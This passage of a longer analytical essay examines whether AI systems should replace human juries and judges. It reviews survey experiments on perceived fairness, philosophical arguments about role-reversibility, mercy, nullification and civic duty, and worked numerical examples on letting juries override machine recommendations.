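In both experiments, a hearing and an easy decision each added about 0.3 points on average. The gains in the table are slightly smaller for the algorithm, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Neither was enough alone, since an algorithm that held a hearing still scored lower than a human who didn't. An algorithm that offered both did about as well as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", but a human who offered both would still be ahead.

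The 0.58-point gap is real but not enormous. It is about a third of the standard deviation of individual ratings, which the reported standard error implies was about 1.8 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read about the algorithm would give a higher rating than a random person who read about the human about 41% of the time. The effect of a hearing may be larger than measured, because about a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had one.

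### Do people want a human or a good decision?

Participants also rated how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, how well it understood John, and whether he would feel that he had a say. Chen and colleagues used these answers to estimate how much of the gap each belief explained:

- accuracy: 29.3%
- thoroughness: 27.3%
- understanding John's perspective: 12.0%
- giving John a voice: 2.0%

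If this is right, people prefer human judges mostly because they expect better decisions from them, and a machine that proved more accurate could win them over. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people's beliefs about how well the judge would decide, only whether the judge was a human or a machine. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may call it unfair and also guess that it is inaccurate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on strong assumptions they can't check.

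The stories described both the judges and the algorithm as predicting risk to "a very high degree of accuracy", without giving figures, yet people thought the algorithm was less accurate. A useful follow-up study would tell some participants how many innocent people a jury and a machine each convict, and test whether the fairness gap shrinks as the machine's record improves. That would show whether the better-decision argument persuades the public as well as law professors.

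### From judges to juries

Chen and colleagues studied decisions by judges and an arbitrator, not juries. In their bail story, the decision depends on predicting what John will do, and in their sentencing story, it depends on what he deserves. The refund story is closest to a jury's work because the arbitrator has to decide a disputed fact, but a dispute over a smudged lens is much less serious than a murder charge.

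A jury trial already includes a long hearing, so a machine that replaced only the jury couldn't gain an advantage by adding one. It could gain an advantage by explaining its verdict, since juries give no reasons. If the bail results carried over, an understandable verdict would close about half of the 0.58-point gap. That would require something like the flowchart in the experiment, though, not just a fluent justification written by an LLM. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that someone could design an AI court to seem fair, with long hearings that never change the result and soothing explanations that aren't true.

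People might also accept a machine in place of a judge but refuse one in place of a jury. *Public Opinion on the Jury Trial*, evidence submitted to the British Parliament about the bill to restrict jury trials, cites earlier research that found widespread support for juries in England and Wales. Black people were more likely than others to say they would choose a jury over a judge or magistrate if charged with a crime.

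### More impartial, but not my first choice

People can think a machine is less biased than a human and still not want it to judge them. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where a manager made the hiring decision and one where an AI did. On average, they rated the AI as more impartial (4.2 on a scale from −10, where the human is more impartial, to +10, where the AI is), but 76.7% chose the manager.

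One reason was self-interest. Participants thought they had a better chance of getting the job from a human, and one complained that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm". Fairness also requires more than impartiality. A judge who ignored half the evidence in every case would be impartial but not fair, and Chen and colleagues' participants doubted that the algorithm was thorough. So people can consistently think that an AI judge is both less biased and less fair.

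Preferences changed when people expected the human to be biased. In a second experiment, 369 people chose between a biased human and an impartial AI for decisions about jobs, lay-offs, university places and loans.

| The human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the participant's favour | 63% | 37% |
| Against the participant | 19% | 81% |
| Could go either way | 37% | 63% |

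In a third experiment, Claudy and colleagues told people that others in their profession looked down on them, but did not say that the interviewer was biased. This raised the share who chose an AI interviewer from 19% to 41%, so most still preferred the human. Suspecting bias had less effect than being told about it outright, and defendants usually only suspect it.

These choices raise a problem for Hodgson's proposal to let defendants choose between a jury and an algorithm, although they weren't about courts. A defendant who expected prejudice would probably pick the algorithm, which could prevent wrongful convictions. But a popular local businessman would probably pick the jury, so wrongful acquittals by sympathetic jurors would continue.

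The AI in the second experiment was also impartial by definition. Wang (2023) asked 806 people whether doctors should consult an AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly in favour) to 6 (strongly against). The average was 2.9 when neither the doctor nor the AI was biased, 2.4 when only the doctor was, 3.9 when only the AI was, and 3.2 when both were. In courts, both the humans and the AI would probably be biased, and in that case people were no more in favour of the AI than when neither was biased, even though they knew about the human bias.

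Polls on AI judges are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Americans' Verdict*, a Harris Poll survey of 2,002 Americans from spring 2023, found that nearly half said they would prefer an AI judge if they were in court. Eight in ten thought the courts were biased. Claudy and colleagues' results suggest that more people will accept an AI judge if pollsters first remind them of bias in the courts.

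### When a human has the last word

People object much less to AI if a human makes the final decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer et al., 2026) reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, in which 7,651 participants read about a human judge, an algorithm, or a human who considered an algorithm's recommendation. Adding the human closed the fairness gap between the algorithm and the human judge, even if the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment with 264 people. Participants rated AI judges as less fair than human ones, but rated human judges working with AI about as highly as humans alone.

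If a human's quick glance at an algorithm's verdict reassures the public as much as a careful review, a court has little incentive to pay for the review. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call this risk "human-washing", because a human's nominal approval could make a bad algorithm look respectable.

But people do seem to notice when a judge leaves the decision entirely to a machine. In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) told 1,800 Americans about a judge who relied on expertise, combined it with an AI tool, or relied fully on the tool. Participants rated legitimacy and procedural fairness from 1 to 5 and picked words to describe what they had read. The researchers added a point for each positive word and subtracted one for each negative word.

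| The judge relied on | Words | Legitimacy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 7.20 | 3.32 | 3.44 |
| Expertise and AI | 5.59 | 3.24 | 3.35 |
| AI | 1.41 | 3.14 | 3.21 |

Unlike in the other experiments, the judge who combined expertise with AI scored lower than the judge who used no AI, a small but statistically significant difference. The judge who relied fully on AI scored lowest, even though a human still officially made the decision. People may tolerate a hurried review by a judge, but not complete reliance on AI.

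The drop is much bigger in the words than in the ratings, probably because the legitimacy scale included general statements such as "Judges are fair and impartial". Reading about one judge is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of all judges. Similarly, a few bad machine verdicts might do little damage to trust in the courts, but a national program would produce many more.

### Race and experience of the courts

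People who expect prejudice from human judges have more reason to welcome a machine, and some evidence suggests they do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Kim and Peng, in which Americans generally preferred human judges but ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* describes an online experiment in which the gap in perceived fairness between human and robot courts was smaller among Black participants than among white ones.

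In the 2026 experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, human review closed the gap completely for white and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. Perhaps a human reviewer is less reassuring to people who already distrust human judges, but the experiments don't establish this.

Fine and colleagues' results don't clearly support their claim that Black participants were more open to AI-assisted decisions. Black participants gave higher average legitimacy ratings (3.30) than white (3.21) or Hispanic (3.19) participants. But those averages include ratings of the judge who used no AI, and the effect of AI on legitimacy didn't differ significantly by race.

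Experience of the courts may matter too. In a March 2025 survey, Americans who had served on a jury in the past five years rated the courts as more legitimate than other respondents did, even after the researchers accounted for age, education, income, party and race (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Jury service boosts public trust in courts but fewer Americans are serving*). Jury service may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted the courts may have been more likely to answer the summons.

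### Answers without consequences

These experiments measured people's opinions but not whether they would obey a verdict, and nobody in them went to jail or lost a refund. A person who rates a robot judge 4 out of 7 for fairness might accept its verdict without complaint, or might fight it for years if it sent her brother to prison. We therefore can't estimate from these experiments how many more people would defy a court if its fairness rating fell by half a point.

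Attitudes may also change as people get used to AI, though the evidence on familiarity is mixed. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia collected their data before ChatGPT existed, when few people had used a computer that could respond to their arguments. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who often used AI were more willing to accept it in various jobs, while those who understood its ethics and limitations were less willing. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), neither using generative AI nor trusting the legal system predicted whether people would accept the risks of AI in law.

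Opinions of human courts also change. The share of Americans with high or moderate trust in the Supreme Court fell from 68% in 2019 to 41% in March 2025, according to the Annenberg survey. The fairness gap could therefore close because people think less of judges, even if the machines don't improve.

Real disputes would provide better evidence. The American Arbitration Association could compare how often losing companies pay promptly in AI-assisted cases and in ordinary ones. But the companies in the AI-assisted cases chose that process, so their behaviour would be a poor guide to how defendants would react if a court imposed it.

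## What do human jurors contribute besides accuracy?

Some philosophers and lawyers would want people to decide who goes to prison even if a verdict program made fewer mistakes of every kind than a jury and the public trusted it. They think jurors do something for the defendant, or for the country, that an error rate doesn't measure.

### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a defence of human judges that would hold even if machines outperformed human experts. They find the usual defence, that people catch disastrous mistakes that machines miss, plausible today but expect it to weaken as machines improve.

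Their answer is *role-reversibility*, the condition that whoever judges could one day stand where the judged person stands. The argument can be reconstructed like this:

1. Citizens of a democracy are equals, so none of them is entitled to judge the others from above.
2. One citizen can judge another and remain her equal only if their roles could have been the other way round.
3. Jurors meet this condition because they live under the same criminal law as the defendant and could stand trial themselves.
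4. A machine can't stand trial or suffer punishment, so it doesn't meet the condition, however accurate it is.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that a jury's verdict is an act of self-rule because the people who apply the law also have to live under it. A juror who understands this can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I".

They use the criminal jury as their main example. They think the ideal explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they don't claim that anyone invented the jury to serve that ideal. Random selection fits the ideal well. A juror usually serves for one trial, and the next summons may go to someone the last jury acquitted. A professional judge also has to obey the criminal law, but few of the people she sentences will ever have a chance to judge her.

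Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that courts will be ready for robot jurors when there are robot defendants. A sympathetic review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, agrees that even a very sophisticated robot couldn't experience punishment as a human does; as far as anyone can tell, a program would lose nothing by being imprisoned.

### Does a machine need to be vulnerable?

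In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts role-reversibility for human judges but doubts that machines need it. He calls it a *formal* ideal, roughly one about how an institution is set up, and argues that it matters because it serves *substantive* ends, the good things we want the institution to achieve. If a machine can achieve those ends in another way, a court may not need role-reversibility.

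For example, an aristocrat whom no court could try for theft would have little reason to care whether the penalty for theft was cruel, but she would have a reason if she could face that penalty herself. A program has no property to protect and no class to favour, so it may not need that incentive. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) even argue in *Rule by Automation* that automating officials' decisions can make citizens freer and more equal, because it gives some people fewer opportunities to dominate others.

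The people who own and configure a program have interests. But if the program judges everyone, the politicians who choose its standard of proof are subject to it too. Role-reversibility could therefore still exist among the people who make the rules, even though the program that applies them could never be a defendant.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that they value role-reversibility for its own sake. They later called it a "deontic" reason for human judgement, one that holds even if machines produce better results in every way. That makes their position hard to refute, but also hard to defend to someone who doesn't already share it. They still have to explain why a program's invulnerability makes a defendant less than equal if the program treats him fairly and nobody can use it to dominate him.

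### How exposed are real jurors?

Many jurors are unlikely ever to be in the defendant's position. Prosecutors could in theory charge any juror with robbery, but a retired headteacher from a rich suburb knows she will almost certainly never be charged. The gap between jurors and defendants is even wider where jury pools underrepresent Black or poor people, as in the Florida and Texas studies.

Some defendants can't become jurors either. A foreign citizen can stand trial in an American court but can't serve on its juries. The same is true of a 17-year-old, like the fictional defendant in the North Carolina mock trial. Most American states also exclude at least some people with felony convictions, sometimes permanently.

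Defenders of the ideal can fairly reply that these are reasons to improve juries, not to abandon them. But they then can't claim that a poor defendant tried by twelve wealthy strangers already has the benefit that a machine would take away.

Such jurors do share some things with the defendant. They can imagine losing their freedom or being separated from their children, and a woman who will never rob anyone may worry about what her son might do. This exposure is weaker than the ideal seems to require, but it is probably the most that many real juries can offer.

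### Can a machine show mercy?

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, later argued that role-reversibility makes mercy easier. They drew on a tradition from Anaximander and Aristotle to Seneca, and concluded that mercy is essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, "even in principle".

Mercy means treating someone less harshly than he deserves. Suppose a rule gives a shorter sentence to every offender who has a sick child. Such an offender is then entitled to the reduction, and a judge who grants it is only following the rule. If machines can only follow rules, any leniency in their decisions won't be mercy.

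Brennan-Marquez seems to have softened this claim since. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argued in a February 2026 lecture that legal rules can't fully explain mercy, so it will be "far harder to automate" than justice. This weaker claim is easier to defend. An LLM doesn't work through a list of legal rules, and it can recommend leniency for a reason nobody wrote down in advance. People can argue about whether this is real mercy, but the distinction may not matter to a prisoner who is released early because of it.

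Models may be bad at deciding when to be lenient. In Wu's JuryBench experiment, a statement from the defendant made most models harsher, but it also made the human participants slightly harsher, so the experiment is weak evidence that humans are more merciful.

It is also unclear how much mercy courts should show. In *Mercy in Context*, Gray (2024) reports that sceptics such as the legal scholar Dan Markel object to sparing a murderer some of the punishment she deserves. They argue that this treats her better than other murderers, overrides a penalty that voters chose through their representatives, and may even imply a partial licence to kill. Gray thinks mercy belongs to a particular moment in a society's development, and that we should therefore be humble about our theories of it. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) favours a strong role in court for both mercy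 and equity, where equity means departing from a rule when applying it strictly would be unjust.

All this matters more for judges than for juries, since most juries don't choose the sentence. If jurors want to spare a guilty defendant, they usually have to acquit him.

### Refusing to convict

Jury nullification is possible because nobody can punish jurors for acquitting someone they believe is guilty. England established this protection in 1670, after a London jury refused to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead, who had held a religious meeting in the street. The judge fined the jurors, and one of them, Edward Bushel, refused to pay and stayed in prison until a higher court released him.

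In the 1850s, some juries in the northern United States refused to convict people who had helped slaves escape, although the Fugitive Slave Act made this a crime. White juries in the South used the same power to protect men who attacked or killed Black people, such as the killers of Emmett Till in 1955.

The debate over nullification has recently revived. *The Specter of Jury Nullification* links the revival to interest in the trial of Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with killing the head of a health insurance company in 2024. Supporters see nullification as a last resort against laws that conflict with the public conscience, while opponents think it makes the law less legitimate.

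A unanimity rule gives even a small minority of the public some of this power. If a share *q* of the people eligible for jury service would refuse to convict in a certain kind of case, the chance that a random jury of twelve includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *q*)¹².

| Share who would refuse | Chance that at least one is on the jury |
|---|---|
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 93% |

The real chance of blocking a conviction is lower. Courts remove prospective jurors who admit they won't apply the law, and many people who hold out alone eventually give in. One juror also can't acquit anyone, only hang the jury and perhaps force a retrial. But the figures are the same whether jurors object to an unjust law or refuse to convict a white man of killing a Black one, so a rule that makes it easier for jurors to block a conviction out of conscience also makes it easier for them to do so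 out of prejudice.

American courts tolerate nullification but don't encourage it. Since *Sparf v. United States* (1895), judges have not had to tell jurors that they can nullify. In 2003 a federal jury in California convicted Ed Rosenthal of growing marijuana. The judge had excluded evidence that he grew it for medical use, which state law allowed, and several jurors publicly apologised to him when they found out. Jurors can't object to an injustice if the court withholds the evidence of it, and a program working from the same evidence would have the same problem.

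### Should a machine have a conscience?

In one sense, an AI jury could easily nullify, although UNC School of Law reports that Eisha Jain doubted it could. A developer could tell a model to acquit guilty defendants whenever a conviction would be gravely unjust, and LLMs can already discuss whether a law is fair.

Giving a machine the power to nullify would be a bad idea, though. The government that wrote the law would probably also buy or license the program, and it could remove that power as soon as the acquittals became inconvenient. Twelve jurors who disapprove of a marijuana law can free one defendant, but a program that nullified the law in every court would free every defendant and in effect repeal it, perhaps because of a choice that a few engineers made. The court could set the program to nullify in only a random fraction of cases, but then it would convict some people and free others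 by chance.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that having to apply a law to a particular person makes people ask whether the law is right, and warns that they may stop asking if AI systems apply it for them. She cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who claims that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it.

But a country has other ways to deal with an unjust law. Prosecutors can drop charges, parliaments can repeal the law, and presidents and governors can pardon people. Unlike jurors, these officials act openly, and voters can often punish them for what they do. These alternatives work well under a decent government, but they wouldn't have been much help to someone on trial for sheltering an escaped slave, because the government was determined to enforce the law.

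The case for nullification depends on whether we have more reason to fear lawmakers or jurors. A machine that always applied the law could be an improvement where the laws are mostly just and many jurors are prejudiced, but losing the jury would be dangerous where the laws are cruel and ordinary people are not. A government that is becoming more oppressive has the most to gain from abolishing juries, which is a good reason not to give up the power to nullify just because the current laws seem fair.

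### The burden of judging

Critics also worry that a machine would feel nothing when it convicted someone. In a 2026 essay for The Conversation, the political theorist Sonali Chakravarti discusses *Mercy*, a film in which an AI judge tries a police officer for murdering his wife. The officer has 90 minutes to lower his "guilt score" from 97.5% to 92%, or the court will execute him. That cutoff is close to the 91% threshold implied by Blackstone's ratio. Chakravarti objects that a score of any size is the wrong kind of answer to whether the state should punish someone.

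One argument for human jurors is that whoever decides should be troubled by the danger of hurting an innocent person. Jurors imagine themselves in the defendant's place and think about what their verdict will do to him, to the victim and to other people. A program can calculate how much uncertainty there is, but jurors also have to think about what kind it is. Their unease may mean that they need to talk for longer, or that the prosecution hasn't produced enough evidence. If they convict, they take responsibility for doing so despite their doubts.

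Telling one kind of doubt from another doesn't obviously require emotions. Smith's normic support test does it without emotions, by checking whether the defendant's innocence would need an explanation. A program could also list the missing evidence and what would change its verdict. Taking responsibility is harder to automate, and the history of reasonable doubt is useful here.

According to the legal historian James Whitman, whom Chakravarti cites, medieval Christians were afraid to serve as jurors because they believed that judgement and punishment belonged to God. By the eighteenth century, courts had adopted the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt", which Chakravarti takes as an acknowledgement that people are right to hesitate before they punish someone. But Whitman himself argues in *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2008) that the rule, which now protects defendants, began partly as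 a way to make anxious jurors more willing to convict, by assuring them that they could do so without risking their souls if their remaining doubts weren't reasonable.

### Whom does the burden help?

A heavy sense of responsibility could help defendants, because jurors who feel it might examine the evidence more closely or demand stronger proof. Eisenberg and colleagues found that juries often acquitted where the judge would have convicted. This fits the idea, but their study couldn't show that a sense of responsibility was the reason.

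But a court could make a machine more cautious by raising its threshold for conviction. And if anxiety makes jurors more accurate, the jury's error rate already reflects that benefit, so a machine that made fewer mistakes would be more accurate than jurors who had felt the burden of judging. Anyone who still prefers the jury must think the burden matters for some reason besides protecting defendants from mistakes.

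Susienka thinks human judgment expresses what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls *recognition respect*, the respect we owe people simply because they are people. She argues that when a decision will change someone's life, a human being has to "bear the moral weight" by endorsing it for that particular person, aware of what it will mean for him. Even if a program's verdict is correct, nobody has taken responsibility for imposing it on the defendant when an official merely reads it out.

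This explains why some people would find a perfectly accurate machine disturbing. But an innocent man would surely rather have a machine acquit him than have twelve people convict him with regret. If keeping juries led to many more wrongful convictions, it would be strange to defend juries as a way of respecting defendants. Susienka's argument is more persuasive when the machine and the jury would make about the same number of mistakes.

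Susienka's main examples are judges and doctors, and her argument also fits juries less well. She warns that recognition fails when responsibility is spread so widely that nobody feels it. Yet Whitman, whom Chakravarti quotes with approval, says that unanimity gives jurors "moral comfort" by letting them share the responsibility and "diffuse it among themselves". A jury may therefore make conviction easier to bear by weakening the sense of responsibility that Susienka thinks recognition requires.

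The defendant can't tell how seriously the jurors took their task, because he hears only the verdict. They may have lain awake worrying about him, or they may have been drinking and taking drugs, as jurors allegedly did in *Tanner v. United States*. He does know that twelve people had to sit in a room with him and listen to his side, which shows him some respect, but a judge who explains her decision to his face shows him more.

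### Deciding for a reason

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) imagines a syntax monster that knows every statistical pattern in every text ever written. From the papers in a case, it can predict word for word the judgment that a human judge would write. Ebrahimi Afrouzi then supposes that people give the monster the judge's job and it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings.

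If Tom asks why, the monster's honest answer would be that certain patterns of letters usually go together. Another of Ebrahimi Afrouzi's characters, a Martian who predicts judgments by tracking every particle in the universe, could only tell Tom how the particles were arranged. Neither answer is an argument that Tom ought to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and walk away.

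Both decisions lack a *normative rationale*, a reason meant to justify the decision, even if it's a bad one. A judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule has a normative rationale, because she decides as she does on the ground that the rule requires it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI systems, like the monster, decide on the basis of correlations. Better data would make their predictions more accurate but wouldn't give their decisions a normative rationale.

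He doesn't object to the monster working as an economist. If it predicts tomorrow's share prices correctly, nobody needs it to justify them.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks it is enough for an AI judge to write persuasive arguments for its decision, even if they don't describe how it reached that decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that such arguments would only be justifications after the fact. Suppose a judge secretly tossed a coin and then wrote a brilliant opinion in favour of the winner. The opinion might be sound, but most people would think the loser had been cheated. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds that in many cases the law leaves more than one outcome open. In those cases, an outcome is right partly because the court chose it by a proper process, and a good argument added later can't replace that process.

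The argument's weak point is its claim that AI systems only predict what humans would decide or approve of. Developers also train models by rewarding them for correct answers rather than for imitating people. And a system built on correlations might still follow rules, just as a brain built from cells can.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi anticipates the comparison with brains and replies that an algorithm's processes are nothing more than the electrical activity in its circuits, whereas most philosophers think human reasoning can't be reduced to brain activity. But whether an AI system can reason is what the two sides disagree about. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, even as the researchers varied which law applied. Its answers therefore depended on the law, which is some evidence that it was following rules. This doesn't show that GPT-5 treated the law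 as a reason, but we can't observe that directly in human judges either.

### Juries that give no reasons

Juries create a different difficulty for Ebrahimi Afrouzi. If six jurors convict because they trust the eyewitness and six because they trust the fingerprint, it is hard to say what the jury's reason was. He calls this objection "powerful" and sketches three replies, without claiming that any of them fully succeeds.

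One view is that juries decide facts, which don't need a normative rationale. Whether Tom threw a brick is more like a question for an economist than one about what Tom ought to do, so a machine could answer it too. Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits that AI jurors wouldn't be deficient in the way AI judges are, and says this "may not be a terrible outcome".

He could instead say that each juror has a reason even if the jury as a whole has no shared one. Courts could accept that as enough, or treat the jury as a single person with a single rationale, much as the law treats a company as a person. Finally, he suggests that a justification a judge works out after a jury's verdict is better than one written by an AI, because the jurors actually had reasons. If all these replies fail, he would limit his argument to trials without a jury.

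The reply about facts is probably right for cases that depend on a question of fact, such as who threw the brick, but not for cases that also need a moral judgement, as many self-defence cases do.

The other replies depend on jurors' private reasons, which can be terrible. The former police officer on Peña-Rodriguez's jury had a reason to convict, but it was a supposed correlation between nationality and guilt, the kind of basis that Ebrahimi Afrouzi condemns in a machine. Requiring jurors to have reasons doesn't protect a defendant much if nobody can check those reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is therefore a better objection to AI judges than to AI jurors.

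### What jury service does for jurors

In *Democracy in America* (1835), the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville said he didn't know whether juries were useful to the people whose cases they decided, but he was sure they were good for the jurors. He compared the jury to a free public school that is always open, where citizens learn about the law and their rights, and get used to taking responsibility for other people's affairs.

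In Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado (2017), the US Supreme Court called the jury "a central foundation of our justice system and our democracy". Henderson, Edkins and Jensen (2025) quote this description and add that juries can limit the government's power to punish only when courts use them, which happens less and less often. Susienka borrows the philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracy needs citizens who feel "effective responsibility" for their society, and fears that people will lose this feeling if they leave the hardest decisions to AI.

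Some evidence supports Tocqueville's view of jurors. The political scientist John Gastil and his colleagues compared court records with voting records. In a 2002 study of one county in Washington State, they found that people whose criminal jury reached a verdict were more likely to vote afterwards than people who served on a criminal trial without reaching one, for example because they were alternates or the jury hung. This comparison took account of how often each person had voted before. In a larger 2008 study of more than 13,000 jurors from several states, they found that deliberating on a criminal jury increased later voting among people who had rarely voted before, but serving on a civil jury had no clear effect.

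These comparisons are better than asking whether jurors vote more than other people, because jurors don't choose whether their trial ends early. But voting is only one part of citizenship, and the studies don't show that jurors became better informed or more tolerant.

Defendants also have reason to object to the civic argument, because the purpose of their trials isn't to educate their neighbours. In the invented court from earlier, 1,000 jury trials would give 12,000 people the experience of serving. Compared with the machine with the higher threshold, the juries would also produce 40 more wrongful acquittals and four more wrongful convictions, or one more innocent person convicted for every 3,000 jurors.

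Few people would accept more mistaken verdicts just to raise voter turnout, especially when a government could involve citizens in other ways, such as inviting randomly chosen people to debate a new law. If the machine and the jury made the same number of mistakes, keeping the jury would not harm defendants, and the civic education jurors receive would be a good reason to keep it.

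## Must people adopt a machine's recommendation before it binds?

A court could try to keep what jurors contribute by letting a machine recommend a verdict and leaving the jury to accept or reject it. The American Arbitration Association's arbitrators already treat their program's drafts this way. But jurors could then reject good recommendations as well as bad ones, and the most prejudiced juries may be the least willing to accept a good one.

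### The blocking argument

The *blocking argument* turns this worry into a case against requiring human adoption:

1. In some trials, the machine's recommendation is more just than the verdict the jury would return.
2. Biased or careless jurors will reject some of these recommendations.
3. Requiring human adoption therefore makes outcomes less just.
4. A requirement that makes outcomes less just needs a justification strong enough to outweigh the loss.
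5. Unless somebody can supply one, the machine's verdict should bind without adoption.

This argument requires only that people who want a human to have the last word explain why that is worth the drawbacks. Unlike the better decision argument, it doesn't assume that the state owes everyone the best available decision.

We can easily accept that a machine would sometimes be more just than a jury, because even a mediocre program or a coin toss could give the right verdict in a trial where the jurors were bigots. We can therefore infer little from this about whether a court should follow the machine in general.

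Biased jurors would probably reject some good recommendations too. The former police officer on Peña-Rodriguez's jury is unlikely to have changed his mind about Mexican men because of a machine's recommendation. Careless jurors might do the opposite and accept whatever the machine recommended so that they could go home, in which case their review would add nothing.

It does not follow that requiring human adoption makes outcomes less just overall, because jurors who can reject just recommendations can also reject unjust ones. The overall effect depends on how often jurors are right when they disagree with the machine.

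Estlund would also object that a binding machine verdict needs its own justification, even if nobody can think of a good reason to involve a jury.

### The killers of Emmett Till

In August 1955, Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old from Chicago, was visiting relatives in Mississippi. His cousins said he whistled at Carolyn Bryant, a white woman who ran a grocery shop with her husband, Roy. A few nights later, Roy Bryant and his half-brother J. W. Milam took Till from his great-uncle's house at gunpoint and killed him.

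At the trial in September, the great-uncle, Moses Wright, stood up and pointed out the men who had taken the boy. The local sheriff testified for the defence that the body from the river was too decayed to identify. Twelve white men acquitted both defendants after deliberating for 67 minutes. Four months later, when no court could try them for the murder again, the two described the killing to *Look* magazine, which paid them for the story.

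Since the killers confessed, this is one of the few acquittals we know to be wrong. A competent program that read the transcript would probably have recommended conviction, but if that recommendation had needed the jury's approval, the killers would still have been acquitted.

Some jurors later said they had believed the men were guilty, while others still accepted the defence's doubts about the body. A good recommendation might have persuaded a juror who was honestly unsure, but not one who knew the truth and didn't care.

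The case supports machine verdicts less than it first appears to, though. The state of Mississippi would have chosen the program, and the sheriff who testified for the defence would have supplied much of its case file. That November, a grand jury in a neighbouring county refused even to charge the men with kidnapping, so that case would never have reached a machine that replaced only the trial jury.

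Most people in the county where Till's killers were acquitted were Black, but jurors came from the list of registered voters, all of whom were white. Because the jury excluded most of the community, its acquittal is a poor example of what happens when the community has to approve a verdict. Letting Black residents vote and serve on juries would have addressed the problem more directly than using a computer, and a legislature that kept them from voting could also have passed a law adopting a racist computer.

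### When do overrides help?

Suppose a machine recommends the right verdict in 900 of 1,000 cases. The effect of letting jurors reverse its recommendations depends on which ones they reverse.

| | Jury system A | Jury system B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reversed | 200 | 80 |
| Reversals that correct a mistake | 50 | 60 |
| Reversals that spoil a right verdict | 150 | 20 |
| Right verdicts afterwards | 800 | 940 |

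In system A, accuracy falls from 90% to 80% because 900 − 150 + 50 = 800. In system B, it rises to 94% because 900 − 20 + 60 = 940. Overrides improve accuracy only when more than half of them correct a mistake.

That is hard to do when the machine is accurate. If jurors reversed 200 recommendations at random, they would correct about 20 mistakes and overturn about 180 right verdicts. The jurors in system A corrected 50 mistakes, two and a half times as many as chance would, but still did more harm than good. If the machine were right 99% of the time, there would be only ten mistakes to find, so jurors who reversed more than 20 recommendations would lower its accuracy even if they found all ten.

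But this counts every reversal alike. If we apply Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio again, the direction of the reversal matters a great deal. Let *s* be the share of reversals that are correct. When jurors acquit people whom the machine would convict, they do more good than harm if

10*s* > 1 − *s*, which means *s* > 1/11, or about 9%.

When they convict people whom the machine would acquit, they do more good than harm only if

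*s* > 10(1 − *s*), which means *s* > 10/11, or about 91%.

If all 200 reversals in system A were acquittals, the jurors would have saved 50 innocent people and freed 150 guilty ones. Accuracy would still fall to 80%, but by Blackstone's ratio the jurors would have made the outcomes more just. The blocking argument is therefore much stronger against letting jurors reject an acquittal than against letting them reject a conviction.

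### Requiring both to convict

A court could use this difference by convicting only when the machine and the jury both reach a guilty verdict. The machine's acquittals would be final, and its convictions would need human adoption. The table applies this rule to the invented court with 800 guilty and 200 innocent defendants, with the machine at its original setting.

| Who has to vote for conviction | Wrongful convictions | Wrongful acquittals |
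|---|---|---|
| Jury | 20 | 120 |
| Machine | 30 | 40 |
| Both, with unrelated mistakes | 3 | 154 |
| Both, with partly shared mistakes | 14 | 123 |

If their mistakes are unrelated, they both convict 10% × 15% = 1.5% of the innocent, or three people, and 85% × 95% = 80.75% of the guilty, which leaves 154 guilty people free. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, because they judge the same evidence.

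At ten to one, the combined rule scores 184 with unrelated mistakes and about 260 with shared ones, both better than the jury's 320 and the machine's 340. But the same machine scores 240 on its own with a higher threshold. A court might therefore get similar protection for innocent people by raising the machine's threshold, without giving jurors a veto.

The combined rule also wouldn't prevent an acquittal like the one in the Till case, since a racist jury could still free a murderer on its own. The additional acquittals would be most common where jurors cared least about the victim.

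### What judges do with a recommendation

As far as is known, no court has given real jurors a machine recommendation and recorded what they did with it. The closest evidence comes from American judges who receive a program's estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this research and conclude that such programs have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them. They also distinguish three questions: whether a program predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide better with its advice. A program that predicts better than a judge won't improve her decisions if she ignores it when it is right.

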